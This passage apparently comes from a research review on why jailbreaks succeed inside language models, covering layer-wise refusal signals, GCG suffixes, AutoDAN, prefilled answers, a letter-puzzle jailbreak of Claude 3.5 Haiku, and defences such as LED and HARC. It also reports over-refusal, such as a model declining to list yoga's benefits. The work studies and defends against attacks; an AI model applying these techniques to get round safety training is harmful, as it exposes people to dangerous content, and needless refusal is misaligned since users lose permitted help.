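Hu and colleagues did not repeat the tracing on jailbreaks. Under attack, they mainly report how often a detector trained on hidden states flags the prompts. They also tested a simpler score, which measures how far the state at the last token lies along the direction from average harmless prompts to average harmful ones, using a window of mostly middle layers. They set the threshold so that the score flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The following table compares the results with how often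 the undefended models resisted the same kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B resisted | Llama-3.1-8B flagged | Qwen2.5-7B resisted | Qwen2.5-7B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 96.9% | 13.3% | 97.9% | 50.4% |
| GCG suffix | 88.3% | 0.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN template | 54.4% | 18.0% | 55.6% | 61.2% |
| Prefilled answer | 39.8% | 16.9% | 24.8% | 42.3% |

In the GCG row, the score collapses at the end of the prompt, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that suffixes suppress the refusal signal there. But the models still resisted most of the GCG prompts. Qwen2.5-7B resisted 71% of them even though the score flagged none, so a model can refuse despite a low score at the last position. The AutoDAN row also counts against the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing this score, because AutoDAN succeeded far more often than GCG and its prompts scored higher than plain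 harmful ones. The score evidently measures something other than whether the model is about to refuse.

### Attention drawn away from the request

If a suffix leaves the request's states intact, it must work by changing the computation at later positions. Arditi and colleagues examined this with a better-tested measure, the refusal direction. At each layer and post-instruction token, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They tested the resulting candidate directions and kept the one that best removed refusals when erased and caused them when added.

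The resulting direction controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. When Arditi and colleagues erased it at every layer and token, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

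The suffix experiment used Qwen 1.8B Chat and one adversarial suffix that worked well on it. The model received each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last prompt position, the model's state aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the instructions appeared alone or with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. Since the alignment stayed strong with random suffixes, extra text alone doesn't cause the drop.

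They then looked at the eight attention heads that add most to the refusal direction when the model reads a harmful instruction. An attention head gives each available token a weight, and the weights add up to one, so more attention to one part of the prompt means less for the rest. Normally these heads attend mostly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

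Together with causal masking, this suggests that the refusal is lost in the transfer of information between tokens. The states at the request's tokens, which normally lead to the refusal, would be the same as in the refused run, but their information would no longer reach the last position.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on one small model and one suffix. They also measured the attention without intervening on it. How much a head attends to each token depends partly on the state at the last position, which earlier layers may already have changed, so the shift in attention could be an effect of the attack's success rather than its cause. Forcing the eight heads to attend to the request again would test this. The shift alone may also not be enough to explain the lost refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the state at the end of a suffix usually still scores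 as harmful, so heads that attend to the suffix could pick up the harm there.

A later study, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), reached a compatible result. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to a recognisable topic or type of text. The study compared two ways of suppressing the features that lead to refusal: holding the features for harmful content at a fixed value, and adding a suffix. A few suffix tokens did much of the suppressing. The more a token suppressed the refusal features, the less it helped to also hold the harm features fixed, which suggests that both methods act through the same pathway.

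### Refusal heads and compliance heads

A jailbreak can also succeed without removing the refusal signal, if it strengthens the compliance signal more. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues measured both signals in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven attacks. They multiplied the output of each attention head and each feed-forward network by the output matrix, then subtracted the score of a complying word such as "Sure" from that of a refusing word such as "Sorry". This is the same calculation that splits a word's final score into one term per component.

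In Llama-2-7B, head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful prompts, and head 4 in layer 26 contributed most to compliance on harmless ones. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, which shares Llama-2-7B's pre-training. The refusal head's output decodes to fragments of "sorry" and "apologise" on harmful prompts, and to greetings such as "Hello" on harmless ones.

He and colleagues then divided each head's activity under attack by its baseline activity, measured on harmless prompts for the compliance head and on plain harmful prompts for the refusal head. A value of 1 means the head's activity under attack equals its baseline.

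| Prompts | Llama-2-7B compliance head | Llama-2-7B refusal head | Vicuna-7B compliance head | Vicuna-7B refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
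| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that all seven attacks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the compliance signal, but its results don't support the claim about refusal. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head in Llama-2-7B at 0.9997, which is no suppression, and four of the seven attacks leave it at 0.99 or above in Vicuna-7B. The compliance head changes more consistently, rising under every attack in Vicuna-7B and by a large amount under five of the seven in Llama-2-7B.

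The GCG result is the closest in this literature to what the LED paper proposed. Under GCG, a component in layer 21 pushes towards "sorry" as strongly as it does for a refused prompt, but one in layer 26 pushes towards "Sure". Under DeepInception, the refusal head in the same model is almost inactive. So whether part of the refusal remains in the late layers depends on the attack.

GCG also seems to act differently here than in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, where the heads behind the refusal direction lost most of their output. The two studies used different models, and Arditi and colleagues tracked eight heads and a direction inside the model, while He and colleagues tracked one head and its effect on two words. If the GCG averages include attempts that the model refused, those would also raise the refusal head's value.

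He and colleagues decoded example prompts from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B onwards. DeepInception and ReNeLLM prompts produced no refusal words in any of these layers. A GCG prompt had both "Sure" and "Sorry" among its top five words, and "Sure" ranked clearly above "Sorry" only in the last few layers. A PAIR prompt still decoded to refusal words at the last layer, so the model must have opened with a refusal. These are single examples, but the GCG one fits LED's refusal scores of about a half in layers 26 to 30.

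The concentration in late layers calls for some caution, because He and colleagues count only what a component adds directly to a word's score. An early head that works by changing what later heads do isn't counted, however important it is. The method therefore tends to place the components that matter for safety near the output, and it can't rule out the early-layer heads that Yin and colleagues identified. Some of the normalised values are also hard to explain. In Llama-2-7B, three quite different attacks bring the compliance head's value to between 1.0001 and 1.0003, an improbably close match to harmless prompts. The scale may saturate and hide differences between high values.

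Most importantly, He and colleagues didn't switch off either head during a jailbreak. If switching off the compliance head in layer 26 restored the refusal under GCG, that would show that the refusal was present but outweighed.

### Replacing one state in a refused prompt

In their grafting experiment, Zhou and colleagues intervened on a model's hidden states as it processed plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. While the model computed the first token of its answer, they replaced a single hidden state, at layer 23 and the last prompt position, with one from a harmless prompt. They changed nothing else in the run.

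The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B, but only from 0% to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B.

The Vicuna result shows that changing one state at this depth can be enough to lose the refusal, even though the request's tokens are untouched. Zhou and colleagues call layer 23 a middle layer, but it is in the last third of the model's 32 layers. By that point, the state at the last position contains much of what determines the first word of the response, so it is less surprising that this word changes than that Vicuna usually continued without refusing.

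Because the two models share their pre-training, the difference must come from their later training. Llama-2-7B might recover because its last eight layers attend to the harmful request again and restore the refusal before the first word, or it might begin with an agreeable word and then refuse. Recording the first word after each graft would distinguish the two.

The experiment shows that a change at layer 23 can produce a harmful answer, but not that any jailbreak makes that change. Even the first point has little support in Llama-2-7B, where attacks succeeded 5% of the time and the graft somewhat less often. A harmless state at layer 23 doesn't reproduce whatever those attacks changed.

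### Restoring a refusal inside one jailbreak

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that look for the smallest change that undoes a successful jailbreak. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents a method for this called LOCA, which works on one jailbreak at a time because different attacks may suppress different things.

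LOCA compares a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version that it answers. The two prompts usually differ in length, so Kumar and Ahuja first match tokens between them. The post-instruction tokens are the same in both prompts and pair up one to one. For the user's text, Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens from the original request until it is as long as the jailbreak.

They then choose a layer and repeat the following steps, up to 20 times:

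1. Measure how far the jailbroken run's probabilities for the first word are from those of the refused run, using KL divergence.
2. For every token and every sparse-autoencoder feature, estimate how much the divergence would fall if that token had the same amount of the feature as its match in the refused run.
3. Make the most promising change and leave the rest of the hidden state alone.
4. Run the remaining layers again, and recalculate all the estimates.

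The estimate multiplies two numbers:

predicted change in divergence = slope of the divergence along the feature × difference in the feature between the two runs

If one extra unit of a feature lowers the divergence by about 0.4, and the refused run has 1.5 more units of it, the predicted drop is 0.6. The slope is accurate only for small changes, but in Llama-3.1-8B the overall correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.81. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer tested.

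For the jailbreaks, Kumar and Ahuja drew on Kirch and colleagues' collection of 35 attack methods and kept only cases in which the model refused the original and answered the jailbreak. A small number of changes usually brought the refusal back:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layer from which refusals generally return | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 7 | 6 to 8 |
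| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 36 | 9 |

Each change LOCA makes affects one feature at one token, whereas Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction at every token of the prompt. Two earlier methods that average over tokens usually failed to restore the refusal even after 20 changes. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja calculated its estimates only once instead of after each change, so the effect of one change depends on the others.

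In Llama, a handful of small changes at layer 7 can restore the refusal, and the remaining 25 or so layers then carry it through to the output. The late layers could evidently still refuse, but they received the wrong input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks mainly interfere with the late layers.

The later starting points in the other models don't show that those models lose the refusal later. A change close to the output has fewer layers left to undo it, so we expect changes at deeper layers to succeed more easily in any model. The sparse autoencoders also differ between models, and a poor dictionary for the early layers would make early changes harder to find.

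### Which tokens need changing?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the most useful tokens to change depended on the layer. LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's text at layer 3, changed no group much more than the others at layer 7, and changed post-instruction tokens more often at layer 15. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. This matches the diagonal pattern in Hu and colleagues' map, where the effective states lie further along the prompt in deeper layers. The results of these two methods, one used on plain prompts and one on successful jailbreaks, both indicate that the information behind a refusal moves from the request towards the end of the prompt.

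Kumar and Ahuja also report a strong shift from words to punctuation in the middle layers. Some of this shift results from their definition of punctuation, which includes every post-instruction token.

Kumar and Ahuja's worked example is an AutoDAN prompt that puts Llama in an imaginary "Developer Mode" and asks about acquiring firearms illegally. At layer 11, two changes were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a post-instruction token, and the other weakened a feature for code-writing requests at a punctuation mark in the user's text. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack both hid a sign of harm and made the prompt resemble a harmless programming task. At layer 3, refusal took five changes, which are harder to explain. The last one strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they have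 misinterpreted that feature.

One of their checks raises a more general doubt about such explanations. When they matched the tokens of the two prompts at random, LOCA worked about as well as before. They suggest that most tokens in the original request carry similar safety information. But causal masking prevents tokens before the first harmful word from carrying any information about that word. If a match with such a token works equally well, the change may be helping by removing something the jailbreak added rather than restoring something it suppressed. The weakened code-writing feature in the example is consistent with this. The search also covers thousands of features at every token, so it may find a useful combination under almost any matching.

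Because of that flexibility, LOCA needs a control test on harmless requests inside the same wrappers. LOCA looks for changes that make the first word match a refusal, and Hu and colleagues showed that copied states can make a model refuse even a question about cake. If LOCA could also make the model refuse harmless requests with six changes, its success on jailbreaks would be weak evidence of what the jailbreaks had done.

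The first word is an imperfect measure too. In about 10% of Llama's pairs and 5.5% of Gemma-2's, the refusal and the successful jailbreak began with the same word, so they counted as matching before LOCA changed anything. For example, one jailbreak asked for a numbered set of writing tasks, and the harmful answer began with the Roman numeral "I", which matched the "I" in "I cannot". Kumar and Ahuja also had an automatic grader judge the full answers to 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes. LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the two earlier methods at every layer tested.

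Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and four succeeded. For each of the four, they removed the three features that seemed most responsible, but the model still complied every time. They conclude that the attacks work through distributed pathways. Four cases are weak evidence, and the result doesn't contradict LOCA, because removing three features chosen in one step is a much more limited intervention than making a series of changes that each take account of the last.

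### When the input includes an image

A layer number from a text-only experiment may not apply to other kinds of input. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models that accept both images and text, the refusal signal appears in later layers when the input includes an image than when it is only text.

If a researcher checks only the layer where refusals normally appear for text, a delayed refusal signal looks the same as a lost one. A delay may make these models easier to jailbreak, since it leaves fewer layers in which to turn the signal into a refusal. The delay alone doesn't show that this happens, though.

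The table below lists the layers and tokens each study examined. Only two studies, one by Kumar and Ahuja and one by Wagle and colleagues, changed hidden features during successful jailbreaks. The others traced plain prompts or measured attacks without intervening.

| Study | Models | Attack | Layers | Positions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | none in the tracing | strongest effect in middle layers | strongest just after the harmful word, weaker at the last prompt position | activation patching |
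| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B Chat | one adversarial suffix | no particular layer singled out | last prompt position | alignment with the refusal direction, attention weights |
| He and colleagues | five Llama and Vicuna models | seven attacks | 21 (refusal) and 26 (compliance) in the 7B models | last prompt position | direct contribution to word scores |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | none in the grafting test | 23 | last prompt position | replacing one hidden state |
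| Kumar and Ahuja | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B | successful jailbreaks from a set of 35 methods | from 7 in Llama to 36 in Gemma-3 | user's text in early layers, post-instruction tokens in middle layers | patching single features |
| Wagle and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | four successful prompts out of 30 | no particular layer singled out | not compared | removing three features |
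| Jiang and colleagues | models that accept images | harmful inputs with images | later than for text | not compared | monitoring hidden states |

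## What happens inside the model once it has begun to answer?

Most of the experiments so far stop at the first word of the answer. As the model continues, that word becomes part of the input and gets its own hidden state in every layer. The hidden states of earlier tokens don't change, but attention at all later positions can use the new ones, so one agreeable word can affect everything the model computes from then on.

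The probability of a whole answer is a product, with one factor for each word:

P(answer) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

Suppose a model without safety training gives a harmful request an agreeable opening 90% of the time and completes the harmful answer in 80% of those cases, so it gives a full harmful answer 72% of the time. If safety training lowers only the first number, to 0.1%, the overall rate falls to 0.08% and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But an attacker who gets the model to start with the agreeable opening still has an 80% chance of a full answer. Qi and colleagues make the same argument with an extreme case, in which the first probability is 0 and all the others are 1.

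### When the attacker writes the opening

A prefilled answer doesn't change the prompt's hidden states, so every layer at the last prompt position would decode to the same words as in the refused run, and the last layer would still predict a refusal. The software doesn't use that prediction, because the attacker has already supplied the next words.

This is the closest real case to a jailbreak that changes only the response, and it goes further than LED's suggestion that *some* layers keep favouring refusal. But the attack still works by changing the model's internal computation. The model predicts its own first word at the last prefilled token, where the hidden states differ from those in a refused answer.

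Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this attack in four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A short agreeable opening lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to between 0% and 5% in the other three. Two larger models refused more often, at rates of 24% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 15% (the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3).

The opening has to lead into the harmful answer, because an agreeable tone alone doesn't produce one. When Kwon forced the model to begin by agreeing to write a poem, the model gave no harmful instructions and almost never refused.

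The model might carry on because the opening switches off some mechanism that safety training created, or because it is continuing a text in the direction it has started, as language models do. To tell these explanations apart, Kwon blocked attention from the early tokens of the model's continuation to the prefilled tokens. As a control, Kwon blocked the same total amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Kwon also tested base models, which have had no safety training.

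| Model and measure | Attack alone | Attention to the opening blocked | Same amount blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat, refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat, harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base, harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking attention to the prefilled opening reduced harmful content by about as much in the base models as in the chat model. Kwon concludes that a prefilled answer works mainly through ordinary continuation, and the base-model result makes this convincing. The chat model differs in that it sometimes refuses when the opening's influence is weakened, but blocking attention restored only a minority of refusals. Blocking can't affect the first word after the prefill, because the model predicts that word from the last prefilled token, and later words can pick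 up the opening's influence from it.

Kwon also tried to bring the refusal back by adding a harmfulness direction at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding it to the prefilled tokens and roughly the next seven raised the refusal rate to 42%, about the same as adding it to the prefill and the whole 18-token continuation. Adding it to the second half alone gave a refusal rate of 6%, even at double strength. When Kwon added it only to the tokens the model generated itself, the model refused at most 3% of requests. So this intervention depends on changing how the model processes the opening.

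A restored refusal in a patching experiment doesn't by itself show that the patch put back the information the attack had removed. Kwon replaced the entire hidden state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful prompts, which restored refusals in 100% of cases, but a control using an average state from *harmless* prompts did the same. Any large disruption at that point breaks the continuation, and the chat model then defaults to refusing.

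### Where safety training changes the answer

To show that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues paired their 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position in an answer, they gave a chat model and its base model the same preceding text and compared their predictions for the next token:

KL divergence = Σ P(word in chat model) × log [P(word in chat model) / P(word in base model)]

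The divergence, summed over the vocabulary, drops after the first few tokens in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Qi and colleagues call this pattern "shallow" safety alignment.

"Shallow" here means limited to the first few tokens of the answer, not to the early layers. The model runs all 32 layers for every token it predicts, so a refusal that depends on the first three words of an answer may still involve every layer. Training can also extend the tendency to refuse further into the answer without moving it to a different layer.

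Some of the drop in divergence may have nothing to do with safety. The next word becomes easier to predict as a text goes on, so any two competent models will tend to agree more. Repeating the comparison on harmless answers would show how much of the drop is specific to harmful answers.

An experiment with base models, which have had no safety training, gives more direct evidence that the opening of an answer matters. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote the whole answer itself. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining was enough for both models to continue a refusal once it had begun. A developer can therefore make a model look much safer just by making it more likely to start with a few words of refusal.

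The opening of an answer is also where safety training is easiest to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. After six training steps, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a separate test, when they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, the same type of attack produced harmful answers only 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. These attacks change the weights, so they aren't jailbreaks in the sense used here, but the results support the idea that much of the safety behaviour depends on the opening.

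To extend refusals further into the answer, Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 "safety recovery" examples. Half the time, the model learned to refuse the request immediately. The other half, it saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse from there. They mixed in ordinary instructions, with the model's own original answers, to preserve its helpfulness. The table gives attack success rates before and after:

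| Attack | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

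The model's win rate against a reference model on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefills tested were all within the range of lengths the model had trained on, so the results don't show whether it would recover after several hundred harmful tokens.

The GCG rows suggest that a suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening, which is what the search for a suffix aims at. The model recovers from about 95% of prefilled openings, but nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still succeeded. If a suffix contributed only the opening, the model should resist both attacks about equally well. One likely reason for the difference is that the suffix stays in the prompt, where it can influence every later word of the answer.

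Later work suggests that training a model to resist jailbreak prompts doesn't guarantee that it will resist prefilled openings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such training method against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Averaged over five models, attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but for Llama3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%.

*ShallowDefend* deliberately keeps safety training concentrated in a few positions. It replaces the refusal phrase with a written assessment that leads to an explicit decision, and the rest of the response still depends on that decision.

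### Following the margin from word to word

Two attacks that succeed equally often might still get there differently, one by preventing a refusal from the start and the other by delaying it. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to detect this with a method called Temporal Logit Observability. At each step of the answer, they take the model's scores for a fixed list of compliance words and phrases, such as "Certainly", and average the ten highest. They do the same for a refusal list, which includes "Sorry" and "illegal", and subtract:

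margin = average compliance score − average refusal score

A positive margin favours compliance, the reverse of the convention in the invented four-layer model. All the scores come from the last layer, so the method tracks changes in the model over time, not across its layers.

Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against GCG suffixes, DeepInception and a multi-turn attack that builds up a misleading context, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 model-attack combinations. The average margin over the first five answer tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.680 for the margin at the last prompt position. By this measure, the start of the answer is more informative than the state just before it. But a simple search for refusal keywords reached 0.748, so tracking the margin adds only a little to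 reading the text.

In 40.0% of failed attacks, the margin favoured compliance at the last prompt position but favoured refusal on average during the answer. This happened in only 7.7% of successful attacks. A lead for compliance words before the answer begins therefore doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

To compare different models and attacks, Park and colleagues rescale the margin:

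relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful prompts) / (harmless prompts − all harmful prompts)

Park and colleagues calculate one value at the last prompt position and another over the whole answer, and plot the pair as a point. A value of 0 means successful attacks look like harmful prompts in general, and 1 means they look like harmless ones. Both values are calculated from average margins, using prompts that all have the same attack wrapper.

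DeepInception on Llama and GCG on Mistral had almost the same success rate, 55.0% and 56.7%. Their positions were also close before the answer, at 0.35 and 0.30, but far apart during it, at 0.84 and −0.17. Park and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that attacks with similar success rates can follow different paths.

Both attacks shift the answer in the same direction despite the opposite signs, though they may well differ in how strongly they shift it. On Llama, harmless prompts had a higher average margin than harmful ones (0.72 versus −0.11), as we would expect. On Mistral the order was reversed (−0.52 versus 0.16), which makes the denominator negative. Working backwards from these figures, we find that successful attacks had a higher margin than harmful prompts in general on both models, by about 0.70 on Llama and 0.12 on Mistral.

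Harmless prompts with a GCG suffix had a negative average margin in three of the four models, which raises doubts about what the margin measures later in an answer. In the middle of a sentence, neither "Certainly" nor "Sorry" is a likely next word, so the difference between their scores may have little to do with refusal.

Park and colleagues also compared the margin with hidden states. At a layer halfway through each model, they measured how far the state lay along a refusal direction over the first few steps. As the margin moves towards compliance, the state should move away from refusal. The correlation had the expected sign in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. It was strong for all three attacks on Llama (at least 0.70 in magnitude) and at most 0.50 for Mistral and Gemma. Both exceptions were in Qwen, where the average correlation was about zero. The margin, which comes from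 the output scores, is therefore a reasonable substitute for this internal measurement in Llama, but not in every model.

A simple defence based on the method stops an answer if refusal words haven't taken the lead within five tokens. It lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but had no effect on the multi-turn attack in any of the four models. It stopped no harmless answers to plain prompts, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless answers to prompts in an attack wrapper. A version that also uses the margin at the last prompt position stopped only 12.6% of the latter.

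### Signs of harm in the answer itself

Chua and colleagues looked for harmfulness and refusal in the hidden states of the answer. They averaged the states over the first 32 answer tokens, separately for harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get an answer-side harmfulness direction, and the harmful average from the refusal one to get an answer-side refusal direction.

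The harmfulness signal was low at the end of a PAIR prompt, but once Llama-3.1-8B was writing the harmful answer, both signals were strong at layer 27, as they were under DAN. CodeAttack answers scored higher than harmless ones but well below PAIR or DAN answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while generating it, but too late to change its response.

"Recognises" may be too strong a word, because the harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text. We would expect a harmful answer to score high on it whether or not the model could act on the difference. The high refusal scores are more surprising, because the refusal direction separates refusals from harmful answers, and these answers were harmful. This may be partly because Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so a brief rise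 looks the same as a sustained one. Some successful answers also contain a disclaimer, which could cause a brief rise.

Based on these results, they developed HARC, a fine-tuning method that trains a model to activate both directions on harmful inputs. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the training loss is:

loss = max(0, *m* − harmfulness) + max(0, *m* − refusal)

HARC measures harmfulness and refusal as the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the direction for each. For harmful prompts, the loss reaches zero once both similarities are at least *m*, while for harmless prompts it penalises any positive similarity. HARC applies the same rule to the answer tokens. Further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

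The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The first number in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success, four attacks | 43.0% / 63.2% | 15.7% / 25.7% | 9.2% / 13.3% |
| CodeAttack success | 35.0% / 41.7% | 45.5% / 50.5% | 29.0% / 34.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 10.9% / 9.1% | 23.9% / 33.9% | 3.5% / 2.6% |

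HARC made both models more robust without making them refuse more of the harmless XSTest questions. It helped least against CodeAttack, whose prompts produce little of either signal that the training amplifies. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC, and they found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break it.

The results are weaker evidence for the theory behind HARC than for HARC itself. Each half of the loss raises one signal, and nothing in the loss makes refusal depend on harmfulness. The ordinary refusal training also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers, which may explain some of the difference in refused XSTest questions. When Chua and colleagues trained on the prompt alone or the answer alone, attack success fell by about as much as when they trained on both. So the experiment doesn't show that a defence has to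 act on the answer, even if harm is easier to detect there.

### Answers that change course

In some cases the model pieces the harmful request together only as it writes its answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) revisits a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the team's earlier work. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle and asked how to make one. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the word, began to comply and refused only later.

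The researchers traced which internal features contributed to each word of the answer. Their evidence suggested that Haiku complies if it represents a request as being about a bomb but not about *making* one. In the jailbreak, the instruction to make something was in the user's prompt, while the word "bomb" first appeared in Haiku's answer. The model did not combine the two until it had started to comply, and its tendency to finish sentences grammatically then kept it going.

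With a prefilled answer, the model has computed a refusal by the end of the prompt, and the attacker bypasses it. Haiku, by contrast, had not yet put together the request it would have refused at that point, so a defender looking there for a suppressed refusal might not have found one.

The same pressure can keep a refusal going. When the researchers asked how to *detect* a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out letter by letter, Haiku refused, saying it doesn't give advice about *creating* explosives. According to their analysis, the word "creating" came from combining the topic with the refusal already under way. When they suppressed the refusal features, Haiku continued the sentence with "bomb detection" instead. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work on individual prompts, and the analysis couldn't explain why Haiku began to refuse.

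A model can also start by refusing and then comply. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Vicuna-7B says that it doesn't condone fake identity documents, then lists steps for making them. In another, Mistral-7B says it can't create social media accounts, then writes a profile and sample posts for an account that spreads fake news. The response ends with a reminder that spreading fake news is unethical.

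A test that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would count both answers as refusals. Zhou and colleagues found such tests very inaccurate, particularly for elaborate jailbreaks, and had GPT-4 grade the full responses instead. A test that checked only the opening would make the opposite error with Haiku's answer, counting it as compliance because it began by complying.

The logit lens has the same weakness when a researcher applies it only at the last prompt position. If an answer opens with a disclaimer, the last layer should favour the disclaimer's first word, and earlier layers may decode to refusal too. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the attack failed, or that the model complied despite a refusal in every layer. The PAIR prompt that still decoded to refusal words at the last layer in He and colleagues' study could be an example. To check, a researcher would have to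 decode the position just before the answer turns from the disclaimer to compliance, where the model predicts a word such as "However".

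## Can layers that still favour refusal be used to defend the model?

If part of a refusal survives inside a jailbroken model, a defender could retrain the model so that the refusal reaches the output, or build a detector for the surviving signal without changing the weights. LED retrains the model: it identifies the layers that favour compliance and edits earlier parts of the model until those layers decode to refusals too. The method was motivated by the observation that some layers still favour refusal, but it does not use those layers.

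### How LED edits a model

Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Delete a block of consecutive layers, between one layer and half the stack, and give the shortened model a plain harmful request. If the model now answers it, mark the deleted layers. Repeat this for many requests and keep the layers with the most marks as "safety layers".
2. Decode every layer on jailbreaks that worked, and keep the layers with an average toxic score above 0.5 as "toxic layers".
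3. Add a few middle layers to the safety layers, so that more of the model takes part in refusing.
4. Pair plain harmful requests with refusals, and adjust the weights of the layers from step 3 until the toxic layers decode to the refusals.

Each toxic layer has its own loss in the last step:

loss at toxic layer *t* = −log P(refusal | harmful request, hidden state after layer *t*)

The probability comes from applying the logit lens at layer *t*. If an edit raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls from about 2.3 to 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a similar loss, but only at the model's final output.

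Zhao and colleagues edited layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Mistral-7B, and layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Llama-2-7B. The toxic layers, 29 to 31, keep their original weights in both models, so they decode to refusals after the edit only because their inputs have changed.

### Results from 2024

The edit worked well on Mistral-7B. The table gives attack success rates for the original model, LED and two alternatives, LoRA and SafeDecoding. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, here on the same data as LED. SafeDecoding lowers the scores of harmful words as the model writes its answer.

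| Attack | No defence | LoRA | SafeDecoding | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 34.2% | 14.6% | 10.9% |
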